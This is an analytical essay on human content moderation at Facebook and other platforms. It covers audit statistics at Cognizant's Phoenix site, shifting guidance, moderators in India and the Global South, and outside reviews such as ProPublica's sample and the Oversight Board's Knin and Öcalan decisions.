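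The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% when Newton wrote. A score that high can easily coexist with a lot of disagreement over the posts that require judgment, which are the ones that matter for how independent moderators are. A policy manager at the site told Newton that most posts were mild and had nothing wrong with them. The real split between easy and hard posts is unknown, but if 80% were easy and moderators matched the key on 99% of those, they would need to match it on only 64% of the rest to reach 92% overall.

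### Guidance that changed after the decision

Moderators in Phoenix had several places to look for the right answer. Newton lists Facebook's public and internal guidelines, a 15,000-word commentary called Known Questions that Facebook later merged into the guidelines, the moderators' own discussions, and a stream of posts on Workplace, Facebook's social network for companies. Official changes usually came every other Wednesday, with further guidance almost daily. Workplace ranked posts by how much attention they got, so an old instruction could appear above the one that replaced it. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because of this. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video, then a few hours later told them in a separate post to leave it up.

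BuzzFeed News read 18 of the policy updates that Facebook sent to contractors in 2018 and 2019, which were typically 10 or 20 slides long. One from December 2018 added the vomiting emoji to the rules on bullying, then covered dead suicide bombers, pictures of cannibals, adults soliciting children and dangerous viral challenges. Each change made sense on its own, but moderators struggled to fit them together. For example, the guidelines allowed a post if the user was clearly selling marijuana but did not mention a sale. In a later update, Facebook told moderators to delete such posts under the "spirit of the policy". This worked much like a residual clause, since moderators had to go beyond the text of the rule without being told how far.

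The updates were often late too. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, fans posted his nude magazine centrefold from 1972, and moderators deleted it because it showed pubic hair. By the next day Facebook had told the press that the photo could stay, but it took four days to tell the moderators. In the meantime, moderators could learn the company's position from the news but not from the rulebook.

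Senator John McCain's death two weeks earlier had exposed a gap in Facebook's policy, which treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths but did not define the word. McCain was 81 and died of a brain tumour. Some moderators debated whether a man who had outlived the average American could die prematurely, while others seem to have treated every death as premature, including Aretha Franklin's at 76. Cognizant asked Facebook what the word meant only after McCain's televised funeral. Months later Facebook defined a premature death as one "caused by external forces", such as an accident or murder, which meant that users could mock McCain for dying but not for having cancer.

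Moderators did ask for help with posts about XXXTentacion, a rapper whose murder had left them without a clear rule. Their team leaders told them to keep marking mockery as cruel, even when the post called him an abuser. Facebook eventually told them the opposite, reasoning that he was a violent criminal. But the written exemption covered people convicted of violent or sexual crimes, and he had died awaiting trial, so moderators who knew the text well had good reason to be confused.

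Middle managers filled many of the gaps in the rules. Moderators could not ask Facebook questions directly, so team leaders entered their questions in a spreadsheet, where many went unanswered. Newton's interviewees said that Cognizant managers discouraged questions to Facebook, apparently because they feared annoying a client. When the rules did not cover erotic asphyxiation, a team leader decided that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Another moderator told BuzzFeed News that one manager did most of the interpreting for Phoenix: "The entire operation is leaning on one guy's understanding." Team leaders and this manager exercised much of the independent judgment at Cognizant, and their decisions gave the moderators below them another set of rules to follow.

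### Predicting the auditor

Suppose a moderator has read this morning's update and is 90% sure that a post now breaks the rules. The moderator also suspects that the auditor is still using last week's instructions, and sees only a 30% chance that the auditor will say "remove". Leaving the post up then has a 70% chance of matching the auditor's decision, so a moderator who cares only about the score should leave it up, despite being almost certain that it breaks the rules. The moderator's own judgment of the post matters to the score only as evidence of what the auditor will decide. In Phoenix, removing the post was even less likely to be scored as correct, because the moderator also had to choose the same reason as the auditor.

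Most posts create no such conflict, since a moderator who sees a clear violation will expect the auditor to see it too. The audit also covered only about one decision in 27, so removing a single post on principle carried little risk to the moderator's score, but doing it regularly carried more. If 5% of a moderator's posts were like the one above, a sample of 50 would contain 2.5 of them on average. Following the auditor's likely view would produce 0.75 errors from these posts, and following the moderator's own view would produce 1.75. A moderator with a 95% target can make only two errors in 50, so the extra error uses half the allowance.

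There is better evidence that moderators tried to change auditors' minds than that they knowingly made wrong decisions to please them. Newton describes no one who did the latter, and Miguel applied even the rules that made no sense to him. Moderators had good reason to appeal every error. Cognizant banned them from lobbying QAs, but two former QAs said that it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting at his car after work, and five or six times in a year someone tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling. One dispute he recalled was about how much of a breast a picture showed. He began carrying a concealed gun to work.

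### What 50 posts can measure

A single ruling could matter that much because the sample was so small. With 50 audited posts, two errors give a score of 96% and three give 94%, which is below the target. If errors are independent, a moderator who would match the key on exactly 95% of all their posts has about a 0.08 chance of making no errors in a sample of 50, a 0.20 chance of making one and a 0.26 chance of making two. These add up to 0.54, so this moderator misses the target in about 46% of weeks.

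The table gives the chance of missing a 95% target in any one week.

| True accuracy | Sample of 50 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% |
| 92% | 77% | 72% |
| 95% | 46% | 35% |
| 98% | 8% | 3% |

The target is easier to meet with a sample of 60, partly because of rounding, since three errors in 60 give exactly 95%. A moderator at the site's average of 92% would miss the target about three weeks in four. Even a moderator averaging 98% would miss it about four times a year with samples of 50.

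Newton does not say whether Cognizant acted on single weeks or on a longer record. Four weeks of samples, or 200 posts, would cut the 98% moderator's chance of missing the target to less than 1%. The 95% moderator would still miss it about 42% of the time, because anyone whose true accuracy equals the target will fall short nearly half the time. Real errors also come in clusters, for instance when everyone follows the same outdated guidance post, so weekly scores would vary more than the table suggests.

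Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, had an accuracy target of 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and many workers apparently could not reach it. If Tampa also sampled 50 posts, two errors in a week would have put a moderator below the target. Someone with a true accuracy of 95% would then have missed it in 72% of weeks.

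These odds leave little room for principled disagreement. Slips and bad luck alone can use up a moderator's whole error allowance, so deliberately departing from what the auditor expects can put the moderator over it.

### The case for auditing

Moderators' work should still be checked. Two users who post the same thing should get the same decision, whichever moderator reviews it. In an opinion on Meta's special treatment of powerful users, the Oversight Board said that a review system should treat all users fairly. Meta was then making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. A company can hardly know how many mistakes it makes without checking a sample. One of the professionals in Blackwell's workshops said that if reviewers just followed their intuition there would be "no consistency whatsoever". Another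 pointed out that slow and patchy enforcement helps scammers, who may need only a few days to make a scam worthwhile.

Moderators also have no mandate to enforce their private views. Users did not choose Breen to decide what counts as racist and could not remove him if they disliked his decisions. Many people would agree with him about blackface, which makes his case an easy one for supporters of independent moderators. It is harder to defend independence for some of the moderators in Phoenix, where a colleague of Miguel's called the Holocaust a hoax. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, others began to believe the conspiracy theories in the posts they were reviewing. A policy of giving moderators the final say would have included these moderators.

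Auditors can hold such views as well. One QA in Phoenix tried to persuade colleagues that the Earth is flat, and Randy came to believe that 9/11 was not a terrorist attack, so the second check by Facebook's own staff mattered. Users also did not choose SecPol or Facebook's policy team. But a company-wide rule has two advantages over Breen's opinion. It applies to everyone, and critics can challenge it in one place if they can find out what it is.

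But equal treatment only requires moderators to follow a rule, so they can still argue against it. MegaTech's moderators could apply a rule all week and then object to it in the meeting. A company can also treat disagreement as information about the rule. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, updated in November 2024, describes audits as a way to find gaps in policy as well as to check consistency. BuzzFeed News described a team of contractors in Facebook's Austin offices who looked through decisions for inconsistencies that might mean a rule was unclear. But they complained of a communication bottleneck even though they worked in the same building as Facebook staff.

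### Whether later moderators have more say

The strongest evidence of moderators having a say in policy comes from FanBase, the chat platform whose in-house team Roberts and colleagues interviewed in 2020. One specialist, Amir Bahar, said that "Trust and Safety at FanBase makes the rules", referring to the moderators' own department. The head of policy had founded the team on the idea that "we should all be federal judges", who resolve the case in front of them but can also strike down a bad law. This role was much closer to a judge's than any Facebook gave its front-line staff. FanBase paid the team an average of $90,000 a year, about three times the salary in Phoenix. Its moderators still checked one another's work, and anyone who wanted to delete a very large chat room needed a colleague's agreement first.

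Much of this depended on the team being small. Bahar remembered when ten people could sit in a circle, talk for ten or twenty minutes and leave with a shared understanding that nobody needed to write down. During the pandemic the team grew from 23 people to about 40, and FanBase set up a formal policy team. Facebook had gone through a similar change a decade earlier. Ten of the 19 people interviewed had been at FanBase for seven months or less, and all of them worked in the United States, so they may not have known how the company treated moderators in harder times or in other countries.

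Blackwell held her workshops in 2022 with 33 professionals from technology companies, universities and civil society, and found that moderators had much less of a voice. "Content moderators don't feel they have a voice," said a civil society researcher, although they see the most content and notice all the trends. A former TikTok manager said that communication comes from the top down. Few outsourced moderators took part, so most of this testimony about them comes from other people.

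Companies do ask moderators what they think. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) describes regular site visits with focus groups and one-to-one conversations. But Sarah T. Roberts, one of Blackwell's participants, said workers did not seem free to speak fully during such visits, perhaps because of pressure from management. Newton may have seen something similar when Facebook invited him to Phoenix, where five volunteers told him they felt safe and supported while the head of the site sat beside them. Facebook said the complaints he had heard earlier did not reflect most contractors' daily experience.

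By September 2019 Facebook had also introduced a way for outside moderators to suggest policy changes, according to BuzzFeed News, and Meta was still describing a feedback tool for reviewers in 2024. Such a tool gives moderators access, but it would amount to voice only if their suggestions led to changes in the rules, and neither source gives an example of one that did. Moderators in Phoenix had little time to see whether theirs would, because Cognizant was leaving the content moderation business, as Newton (2019) reported that November in *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*.

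UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* (2025) draws on a survey of 206 moderators around the world and interviews with more than forty. The platforms still largely set the review policies and performance measures, even when another firm employs the moderators. A moderator in Colombia complained that the quality standard changed every month and that the company always took away their bonuses. Many interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay. At some companies, moderators who made a wrong decision had to rewatch the same disturbing material until they gave the right answer, which would give them a strong reason to learn what the auditor wants.

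The union's eight demands include limits on exposure to disturbing material, secure contracts and the right to challenge automated decisions about pay and dismissal. None would give moderators a say in what platforms remove. In June 2019, Axios' *Facebook's contractor mill under the microscope* (2019) reported similar priorities among Facebook's contractors, who had published an internal letter asking for better pay and permission to discuss their work with outside therapists. Moderators may care little about who writes the rules, but some have more urgent things to ask for. One in Tunisia told the union that the only way to meet the targets was to skip meals and toilet breaks.

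## Moderators in India: local interpretation, shortcuts and the charge of cultural bias

The moderators in Phoenix lived in the same country as the people who wrote Facebook's rules. When American platforms sent moderation work to India, some platform staff came to suspect that moderators there were interpreting the rules according to local norms. Hoffman, for example, tells of moderators who removed pictures of kissing under a catch-all clause. Sabrina Ahmad's *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* (2019) collects several more such stories to respond to them.

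One interviewee told Roberts that Indian moderators had repeatedly removed pictures of people in bikinis that the platform's guidelines allowed. The interviewee said that applying a policy based on the culture of the "United States or Western Europe" didn't work. Others complained that the cultural difference was "such a disaster" that they had to cancel the outsourcing. A moderator at a major video streaming platform, whom Sabrina Ahmad calls Samantha, said that her company had dropped its India team. The team had objected to videos as too sexual when, as Samantha saw it, the woman had her clothes on.

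YouTube began moderating from Hyderabad around 2008. Soon afterwards, according to Type Investigations, Mora-Blanco, who worked at YouTube, debated a video of students standing in a circle around two brawling boys. YouTube's rules banned footage of minors fighting for entertainment. Moderators in India had left the video up because they took the boys for adults, but someone flagged it again and it went to Silicon Valley. Mora-Blanco thought it clearly broke the rule, and YouTube took it down.

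Unlike in the disagreement about bikinis, neither office seems to have objected to the rule. They differed over a fact, the boys' ages, which nobody in the story appears to have checked. If the fighters were 19, the Indian moderators were right. Mora-Blanco's answer was treated as correct because her team had the final say.

### A double standard?

Sabrina Ahmad spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute interviewing Indian moderators, executives at the firms that employed them and policy specialists at platforms in the United States. She concluded that the allegations of cultural bias were "largely unsupported". One executive described three weeks of training before any live project, including lessons on the client's culture. A moderator called Kirit mentioned 80 to 90 pages of guidelines and a daily quality report.

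She accepts that this training sometimes fell short on sexual content, but she blames the policies more than the moderators' culture. American moderators also struggle with the policies, and Facebook's reviewers often disagree about hate speech. Her main complaint is that critics blame India for an Indian moderator's mistakes, but blame complicated guidelines or poor training for the mistakes of moderators in general.

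An American case supports her. A former screener at a large video site, who had also taken part in Roberts's research, told Type Investigations that before leaving he quietly began removing blackface videos, which the rules allowed. If he was Max Breen, he eventually stopped following the rule. The screener put his own values above the policy more deliberately than anyone in the Indian stories, but it would be odd to conclude from his case that Americans can't moderate.

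Still, an unclear policy explains why moderators make mistakes better than it explains why the Indian teams always removed too much in the stories about kissing, bikinis and clothed women. Unclear policy and cultural bias are compatible explanations, since moderators may fill gaps in a vague rule with the sense of decency they grew up with. Cultural norms probably did affect some decisions about sexual images, but these stories provide hardly any evidence that Indian moderators are generally more biased.

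People on both sides had interests at stake. Roberts admitted that her interviewees looked down on Indian moderators, and some American firms that were losing work abroad advertised with "Outsource to Iowa. Not India." Indian executives had contracts to protect, and few moderators would volunteer that they were biased. Kirit also called the guidelines good, which does not fit well with the argument that they were to blame.

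Neither side gave error rates. Suppose an Indian team reviews 50,000 swimwear pictures a month, an American team reviews 5,000, and each wrongly removes 1%. The Indian team will make 500 mistakes and the American team 50, so a manager who hears about mistakes one at a time will probably think the Indian team is worse. A fairer test would give both teams the same pictures under the same rule, then repeat this with a clearer rule. If the difference in their error rates disappeared, the wording would have been at least part of the problem, but if it remained, the moderators' outlook or training would be a better explanation.

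### 1,500 items in a shift

Moderators may also make wrong decisions because they are short of time, though both sides of this dispute attribute the errors to culture or policy. For *To let content be or not be* (New Media & Society, 2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial content moderators in India and watched moderators work over a shared screen. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), the moderators assessed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East and routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift. That allows about 19 seconds per item with no breaks. Miguel in Phoenix made about 1,500 decisions in a week.

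*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that the moderators were also expected to be at least 95% accurate, which allows 75 errors on a full shift. Training was vague and the policies kept changing. One freelance moderator's work group received a message that anyone who couldn't meet the targets could leave.

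Chatterjee and colleagues describe four processes that together produce a decision: recognising patterns, drawing on personal perceptions, sharing knowledge with colleagues, and finding more efficient ways to work. They conclude that plausibility rather than consistency drives moderators' decisions. A moderator in a hurry looks for a decision that seems reasonable and will not attract a supervisor's attention, and a colleague may decide differently about the same post.

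#### Skipping the slow option

A 28-year-old audio moderator at an Indian social media platform told the researchers that she would never recommend de-ranking, making a post less visible without removing it. De-ranking took four steps in the software, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. If each step took two seconds, de-ranking would use eight of the 19 seconds available for the whole job.

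Accounts differ on what happened instead. In Chatterjee and colleagues' summary, this moderator skipped posts flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland release, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such content altogether because that was quicker. Both may be true of different platforms, but the effects on users are opposite, since skipping flagged posts benefits impersonators and removing them takes down borderline jokes.

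The moderator's shortcut came from haste. She was not filling a gap, since she knew the platform had an option for these posts, and she expressed no view that impersonators should be left alone. The shortcut therefore counts as noise, though it is unusually regular. Showing her the same posts months later would not reveal this, since she would probably skip them again. A better test would be to change the software so that de-ranking also took two steps. Her habit should then fade if it was based on saving time, but remain if she objected to de-ranking.

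#### Deleting the yellow words

Another moderator, who reviewed text and images, used software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow, which was meant to help her check them in context. Her supervisor told her to make sure that none of the highlighted words remained on the profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering how the user had meant them. Under that instruction, she could delete a comedian's "I killed it last night" as well as a boast about a murder.

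She may have had little choice, because the software often shows a post without the conversation around it. Even a moderator who wants to consider the context may not be able to see it.

Her deletions don't fit any of the three categories well. The supervisor had left no gap in the instructions for her to fill, she expressed no lasting view about the words, and she was following orders rather than making a mistake. Most of the judgment came from whoever chose the words for the software and from the supervisor who told moderators to obey it.

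#### A private list of dos and don'ts

Over time, moderators also reduce the long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts that they can remember. Chatterjee and colleagues found that these lists may favour violations that are ethically unambiguous. A rule against showing beheadings is easier to put on such a list than a rule about satire with four exceptions.

This shortcut comes closest to creating a stable difference between moderators. They remember what they have worked out and apply it to later posts, so two people with different lists could disagree about the same kinds of posts for months. But the lists may differ only because of what each person happened to see in their first weeks or what a colleague told them. When colleagues share their lists, a whole team may also drift away from the written policy.

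The lists also help moderators handle some posts for which the guidelines give no clear answer. But they leave out other rules, which moderators then no longer have in mind.

The interviews and screen-sharing are good evidence that these shortcuts exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The researchers observed the skipped de-ranking and the yellow words in individual moderators' work, but did not measure how many decisions would have changed with more time. The practical remedies they propose are the same number of steps for every enforcement action, a rulebook moderators can search quickly, separate queues for each type of violation, more realistic targets and more secure jobs.

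### How much the contract allows

Moderators in India also differ in what they are allowed to do. Sana Ahmad's *Who moderates my social media* (2023) draws on 35 interviews from early 2019, nine of them with moderators. Social media companies sign service-level agreements with Indian suppliers. The platform usually writes the policies and manages training, while the supplier pays and disciplines the workers.

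Under some of these agreements, moderators can delete a post and ban its author. Under others, they can only tag the post with the policy it breaks, and a quality analyst or team leader may make the final decision. The power to ban users does not necessarily give a moderator more discretion, because the platform's policy still prescribes when to ban them. A moderator who can only tag posts may still have to think hard about which tag fits.

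Moderators who miss their monthly targets first receive a warning. If they keep missing targets, the supplier moves them to simpler work and eventually dismisses them. Sana Ahmad found that moderators tended to adapt rather than resist openly. They asked managers individually for better pay or training, often without success. They also looked for advancement by moving between employers in India's growing moderation industry, which let them leave a bad job but gave them no say in the rules.

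Moderators could reach headquarters in emergencies. In Sana Ahmad's *Within and Without* (2019), a moderator of live streams describes escalating videos of suicide attempts to an office in California, which would alert the local authorities within 24 hours. Everyone involved already agreed that such videos were urgent, so this is little evidence that a moderator could get headquarters to reconsider a policy.

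### Local knowledge under a global rulebook

Platforms could also treat moderators' familiarity with local languages and customs as a strength. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, has investigated how platforms use this knowledge. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared the center's findings on Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages. They found that Meta, X and YouTube generally use one rulebook worldwide, while TikTok adapts some rules to each region.

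Platforms with a global rulebook often don't want moderators to rely on their own sense of what is proper. Moderators in the Maghreb had to approve pictures they knew were immodest by local standards, because the American rules allowed them. This is the reverse of the bikini story, and it is some evidence that people can apply a foreign standard of modesty they don't share.

A platform that wants the same rules everywhere has a reason to ignore what a community finds indecent, but it still needs to know what the community's words mean to recognise an insult. Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, found that large American companies often assign posts to moderators at random, even when they employ native Tamil speakers. Sometimes software translates the post into English and the moderator never learns the original language. A policy employee said the aim was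 consistency. But a reviewer in Europe who gets a bad translation of a Tamil slur can follow the rule and still leave the slur up.

Quechua moderators got posts in their own language but had to judge them by rules that had come from English by way of Spanish. Some harmful expressions had no Spanish equivalent, so they broke no clear rule and stayed up. Elswah and colleagues found that the moderators had little power to change the policy, although they were often the company's best experts on the language.

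Other moderators lacked the local knowledge that their employers assumed they had. The Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) describes how companies might give an Egyptian moderator posts from Tunisia. Moderators there blamed most of their errors on not understanding the language. An outsider might easily attribute those errors to cultural bias.

Kenyan moderators had the same difficulty with posts from Tanzania, where people use Kiswahili differently. A former moderator interviewed for the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) recalled asking the quality analyst for help. The analyst, who was also Kenyan, said to make a decision and discuss it later in training. The company tolerated guessing because it had to clear the queue, but a moderator who guessed wrong was "scored down". Over time the moderators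 taught themselves Tanzanian usage, which improved their decisions even though the rulebook had not changed.

### Local rules and local judgment

TikTok tries to write local norms into its rules. Its moderators had to remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but leave the same video up if it came from Tunisia. One moderator had instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. Kenyans could post about khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not.

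These rules don't give moderators much more say. A Tunisian who removes a Gulf woman's video for her short sleeves is applying TikTok's idea of Gulf norms rather than her own. Measuring cleavage is much like looking for Willner's orange hats, except that the standard varies by region. Moderators repeatedly told Elswah and colleagues that they forgot which interpretation belonged to which region, so rules meant to respect local differences also made decisions less consistent.

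Some local rules do require knowledge that is hard to write down. TikTok allowed nudity in a cultural setting, such as Kenyan women dancing bare-breasted in red ochre at a festival, so moderators had to distinguish a real ceremony from a video imitating one. Experienced TikTok moderators also wrote a list of interpretations for new colleagues because the policies were unclear, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024). New moderators may then have followed their colleagues' judgment while believing they were following TikTok's.

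An online forum in India is the clearest case of a company welcoming moderators' knowledge. When it translated its English policies into Indian languages, a Tamil moderator found grey areas and raised them with the policy team, and these discussions could change the rule. Bhatia and Elswah found that such forums hired Tamil experts who, unlike Breen, had a say in policy through regular meetings or messaging channels with the people who wrote it.

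Local influence can restrict speech as well as protect it. At an Indian social media company, a junior Tamil employee adapted the guidance to local conditions, and users could not criticise Periyar, a revered campaigner against caste oppression, on the Tamil version of the platform. A policy lead thought nobody had written this rule down. Platforms with global rules argue that uniformity helps them resist governments that want to silence critics. Elswah and colleagues warn that local rules may suppress speech about women's or LGBTQ+ rights.

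A removal from 2012 illustrates the danger of moderators applying local norms. Dana Bakdounes, a Syrian protester, posted a picture of herself unveiled and in a tank top, with a sign supporting women's equality. Conservatives reported it as obscene, and a Facebook moderator removed it. Facebook apologised after a public protest, according to Type Investigations. The moderator's nationality and reasons are unknown, so it is unclear whether local norms caused the removal, but a moderator who enforced the complainants' norms would also have removed the picture.

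Local knowledge can also help moderators resist demands from local authorities. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, has Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. A member of its team told the Center for Democracy and Technology that when state officials demand the removal of a post, the platform often refuses because its reviewers understand why the officials want it removed. This approach requires many human reviewers from the right countries, and it is unclear whether a much larger platform could afford them.

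## Disputed posts: what outside reviews of Facebook's decisions found

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who worked in moderation and described how they decided. Journalists and appeal bodies have instead examined Facebook's decisions on individual posts and asked whether they followed the company's own rules.

### ProPublica's 49 posts

In 2017 ProPublica collected more than 900 posts from readers to find out how Facebook applied its hate speech rules. According to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules Allows Vile Posts*, it then asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them. The readers who sent in these 49 thought moderators had made a mistake, usually by leaving hate speech up but in a few cases by deleting legitimate posts.

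Facebook admitted that its reviewers were wrong about 22 posts and defended its decisions on 19. Another six broke the rules, but no reviewer had ruled on them because users had flagged them incorrectly or the author had deleted them. Facebook said it had too little information about the last two. The company therefore admitted a mistake in 54% of the 41 posts that a reviewer had decided and Facebook could check.

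In *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, Osofsky gave Facebook's own count of 28 posts that broke the rules and 19 that the company had rightly kept up. The 28 are evidently ProPublica's 22 plus the six that nobody had judged. The description of the 19 is slightly inaccurate, since one of the decisions Facebook defended to ProPublica was the removal of a post saying "Men really are trash".

ProPublica also found pairs of similar posts with different outcomes. One reader reported a graphic picture with a caption saying that the only good Muslim was a dead one, and Facebook replied that the post broke no specific rule. Yet Facebook removed a one-line comment without a picture, "Death to the Muslims". Both broke the rules, and Facebook took the picture down after ProPublica asked about it.

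Even this pair is an imperfect comparison, because users had reported the comment repeatedly. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of removing such a post, a single review would usually leave it up, but at least one of five independent reviewers would remove it 83% of the time. Some activists had realized this and reported the same posts in groups, although Facebook said it capped how many times it reviewed a post.

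In another pair, Facebook left up a picture of a woman in a shopping cart, as if she were merchandise, but eventually removed a picture of a bloodied woman in a cart with a caption about returning a defective sandwich-maker. Facebook had a rule against mocking victims of serious injuries, so the moderators may have followed the rules both times. Facebook also defended leaving up a photo of a Black man with a fried chicken bucket on his head and a caption about food stamps, because it contained no specific attack on a protected group.

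### Inconsistency, misreading and bad rules

The critics who sent in these posts were complaining about different kinds of failure. Moderators can decide the same kind of post differently, as they did with the two attacks on Muslims. They can consistently read a rule in a way its owner did not intend. They can also apply a bad rule faithfully, as many people would say they did with the photo of the Black man, and then the complaint is about the policy team.

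| | Would a second moderator agree? | Does the decision follow the rule? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Often not | Sometimes | More time, training or checking |
| Consistent misreading | Yes | No | Clearer wording |
| Faithful application of a bad rule | Yes | Yes | A different rule |

Duplicate review and audits can both miss a misreading that everyone shares. Even a perfect audit of moderators will not reveal a bad rule, because auditors mark decisions that follow the rule as correct.

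### Why contested posts can't give an error rate

ProPublica's 54% is weak evidence of how often Facebook's moderators were wrong in general. A post was included only if somebody saw it, disagreed with the decision and sent it in, and reporters then chose it from more than 900. Those submissions were also a small fraction of Facebook's decisions, since the company was deleting about 66,000 posts a week that had been reported as hate speech.

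Suppose moderators make 100,000 decisions and get 5% of them wrong. If users contest 20% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, an appeal body will see 1,000 wrong decisions and 950 right ones, and will overturn 51%. Now suppose a second group of moderators makes the same number of decisions and gets 20% wrong, but users contest only 5% of the wrong decisions and still 1% of the right ones. The appeal body will see 1,000 wrong decisions and 800 right ones, and will overturn 56%. The second group makes four times as many mistakes, but the overturn rate hardly changes.

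Estimating an overall error rate requires a random sample of decisions, and giving many people the same posts is even better for measuring agreement. Facebook audited random samples but published little about the results. Critics often instead use a figure from *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report by Barrett (2020) for New York University's Stern business school. Barrett quoted Mark Zuckerberg's admission that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, then applied a 10% error rate to three million posts a day to get 300,000 daily mistakes.

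Zuckerberg made the admission in a note published on 15 November 2018. In the copy that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released with its correspondence, the sentence includes the words "depending on the type of content", which Barrett left out. So the error rate may have exceeded 10% only for difficult subjects such as hate speech, and been far lower for the rest. Zuckerberg did not explain how Facebook had measured the rate or which types of content were worst. He also wrote that Facebook reviewed more than two million items a day. At that volume, Barrett's estimate would fall to about 200,000 mistakes a day, even if the 10% applied to everything.

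In a press call the same day (Facebook, 2018), Zuckerberg said only that reviewers "make a fair number of mistakes". According to Vice, Facebook was aiming for an error rate below 1%, so the admission went against the company's interest and is therefore credible. It is also roughly in line with the 92% accuracy score at the Phoenix site, but it is a rough estimate with no published method.

Facebook also decided what counted as a mistake. Zuckerberg wrote that the vast majority of mistakes came from enforcing the nuances of the policies rather than from disagreement about what the policies should be.

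### The rats of Knin

On the same call, Zuckerberg announced plans for an independent body that could decide whether posts should stay up, which became the Oversight Board. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. The Board publishes far more detail about each case than ProPublica could get from the company.

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* concerns a video that a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. Someone had edited Disney's cartoon of the Pied Piper so that the town overrun by rats was Knin, the capital of a self-declared Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook the town in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors. In the video, the piper leads the rats out of Knin and into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after. The video doesn't name Serbs.

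Users reported the video 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta told the Board that human reviewers had found no violation about 40 times, mostly on appeal. All the reviewers spoke Croatian, and none escalated the video to a specialist team. Once reviewers had cleared it a certain number of times, software began rejecting new reports. By the time the Board ruled in June 2022, the video had more than 380,000 views.

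The Board sometimes refers to about 40 moderators, but Meta was counting decisions, so fewer people may have been involved. Either way, random mistakes are a poor explanation, and the reviewers almost certainly interpreted the rule the same way. If each decision had carried an independent 10% chance of removal, the chance of 40 in a row without a removal would have been about 1.5%.

Meta's policy banned comparing people of a particular ethnicity with animals seen as inferior, and its internal guidance mentioned vermin. The Board concluded that reviewers thought the comparison had to be explicit. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy and not consider the user's intent, so that their decisions would be consistent, and in this case they all were.

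When the Board chose the case for full review in January 2022, the policy team agreed with the earlier reviewers that the video did not violate the letter of the hate speech policy, but removed it for violating the policy's spirit. Later, while drafting an explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had also violated the letter and that every earlier review had been wrong. About 40 decisions came to count as errors because Meta had changed its reading of the rule.

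This makes the Knin case a less obvious misreading than the Board's summary suggests. The Board thought the rule already covered implicit references, but it accepted that the wording did not make this clear. The people responsible for the text also read it narrowly, so moderators can hardly be blamed for doing the same.

Some of the reviewers probably got the joke, since the comments under the video show that other Croatian speakers did. But to remove the video they would have had to rely on their knowledge of the war and guess the user's purpose, which their instructions discouraged. They could have escalated it instead. Meta said it encouraged them to do so when they were in doubt or when a post was "trending", but it had not given them a clear threshold for trending. And a reviewer who was sure that the rule required an explicit comparison would not have escalated out of doubt.

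The policy team overruled the reviewers, and the Oversight Board then had the final say over the post. The Board found that the video also broke the rule against violent threats, which Meta continued to deny. The Board had less power over the rule itself. It recommended telling reviewers that implicit references count, but noted in a later case that Meta had only partially followed this advice.

### An exception that went missing

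Abdullah Öcalan, a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in prison on a Turkish island since 1999. Facebook had designated Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous and removed posts that supported them. The Oversight Board decision *Öcalan's isolation* is about an American Instagram user who posted Öcalan's picture in January 2021 and encouraged people to discuss ending his solitary confinement. Software flagged the post and a moderator removed it. The user appealed, and a second moderator also found a violation.

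After the Board selected the case, Facebook discovered that its guidance allowed the post. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, the company had written an exception for discussing a designated person's conditions of imprisonment. In 2018 it failed to transfer the exception to a new review system. The exception remained in a training annex, where it was hard to find, and Facebook acknowledged that the reviewer in this case did not have access to it. The company had not shared the exception within its policy team either.

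The moderators were therefore applying different rules from the ones Facebook had meant to give them. Sending the post to a second reviewer did not help, because both reviewers had the same incomplete instructions. An auditor working from those instructions would presumably have marked the removal as correct. A moderator who remembered the exception from 2017 and left the post up, as Facebook intended, could have lost a point in the weekly audit.

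Facebook said it could not determine how many other posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. It also did not collect error rates for exceptions that appeared only in internal guidance, so moderators could have scored well for about three years while removing posts that the company had decided to allow.

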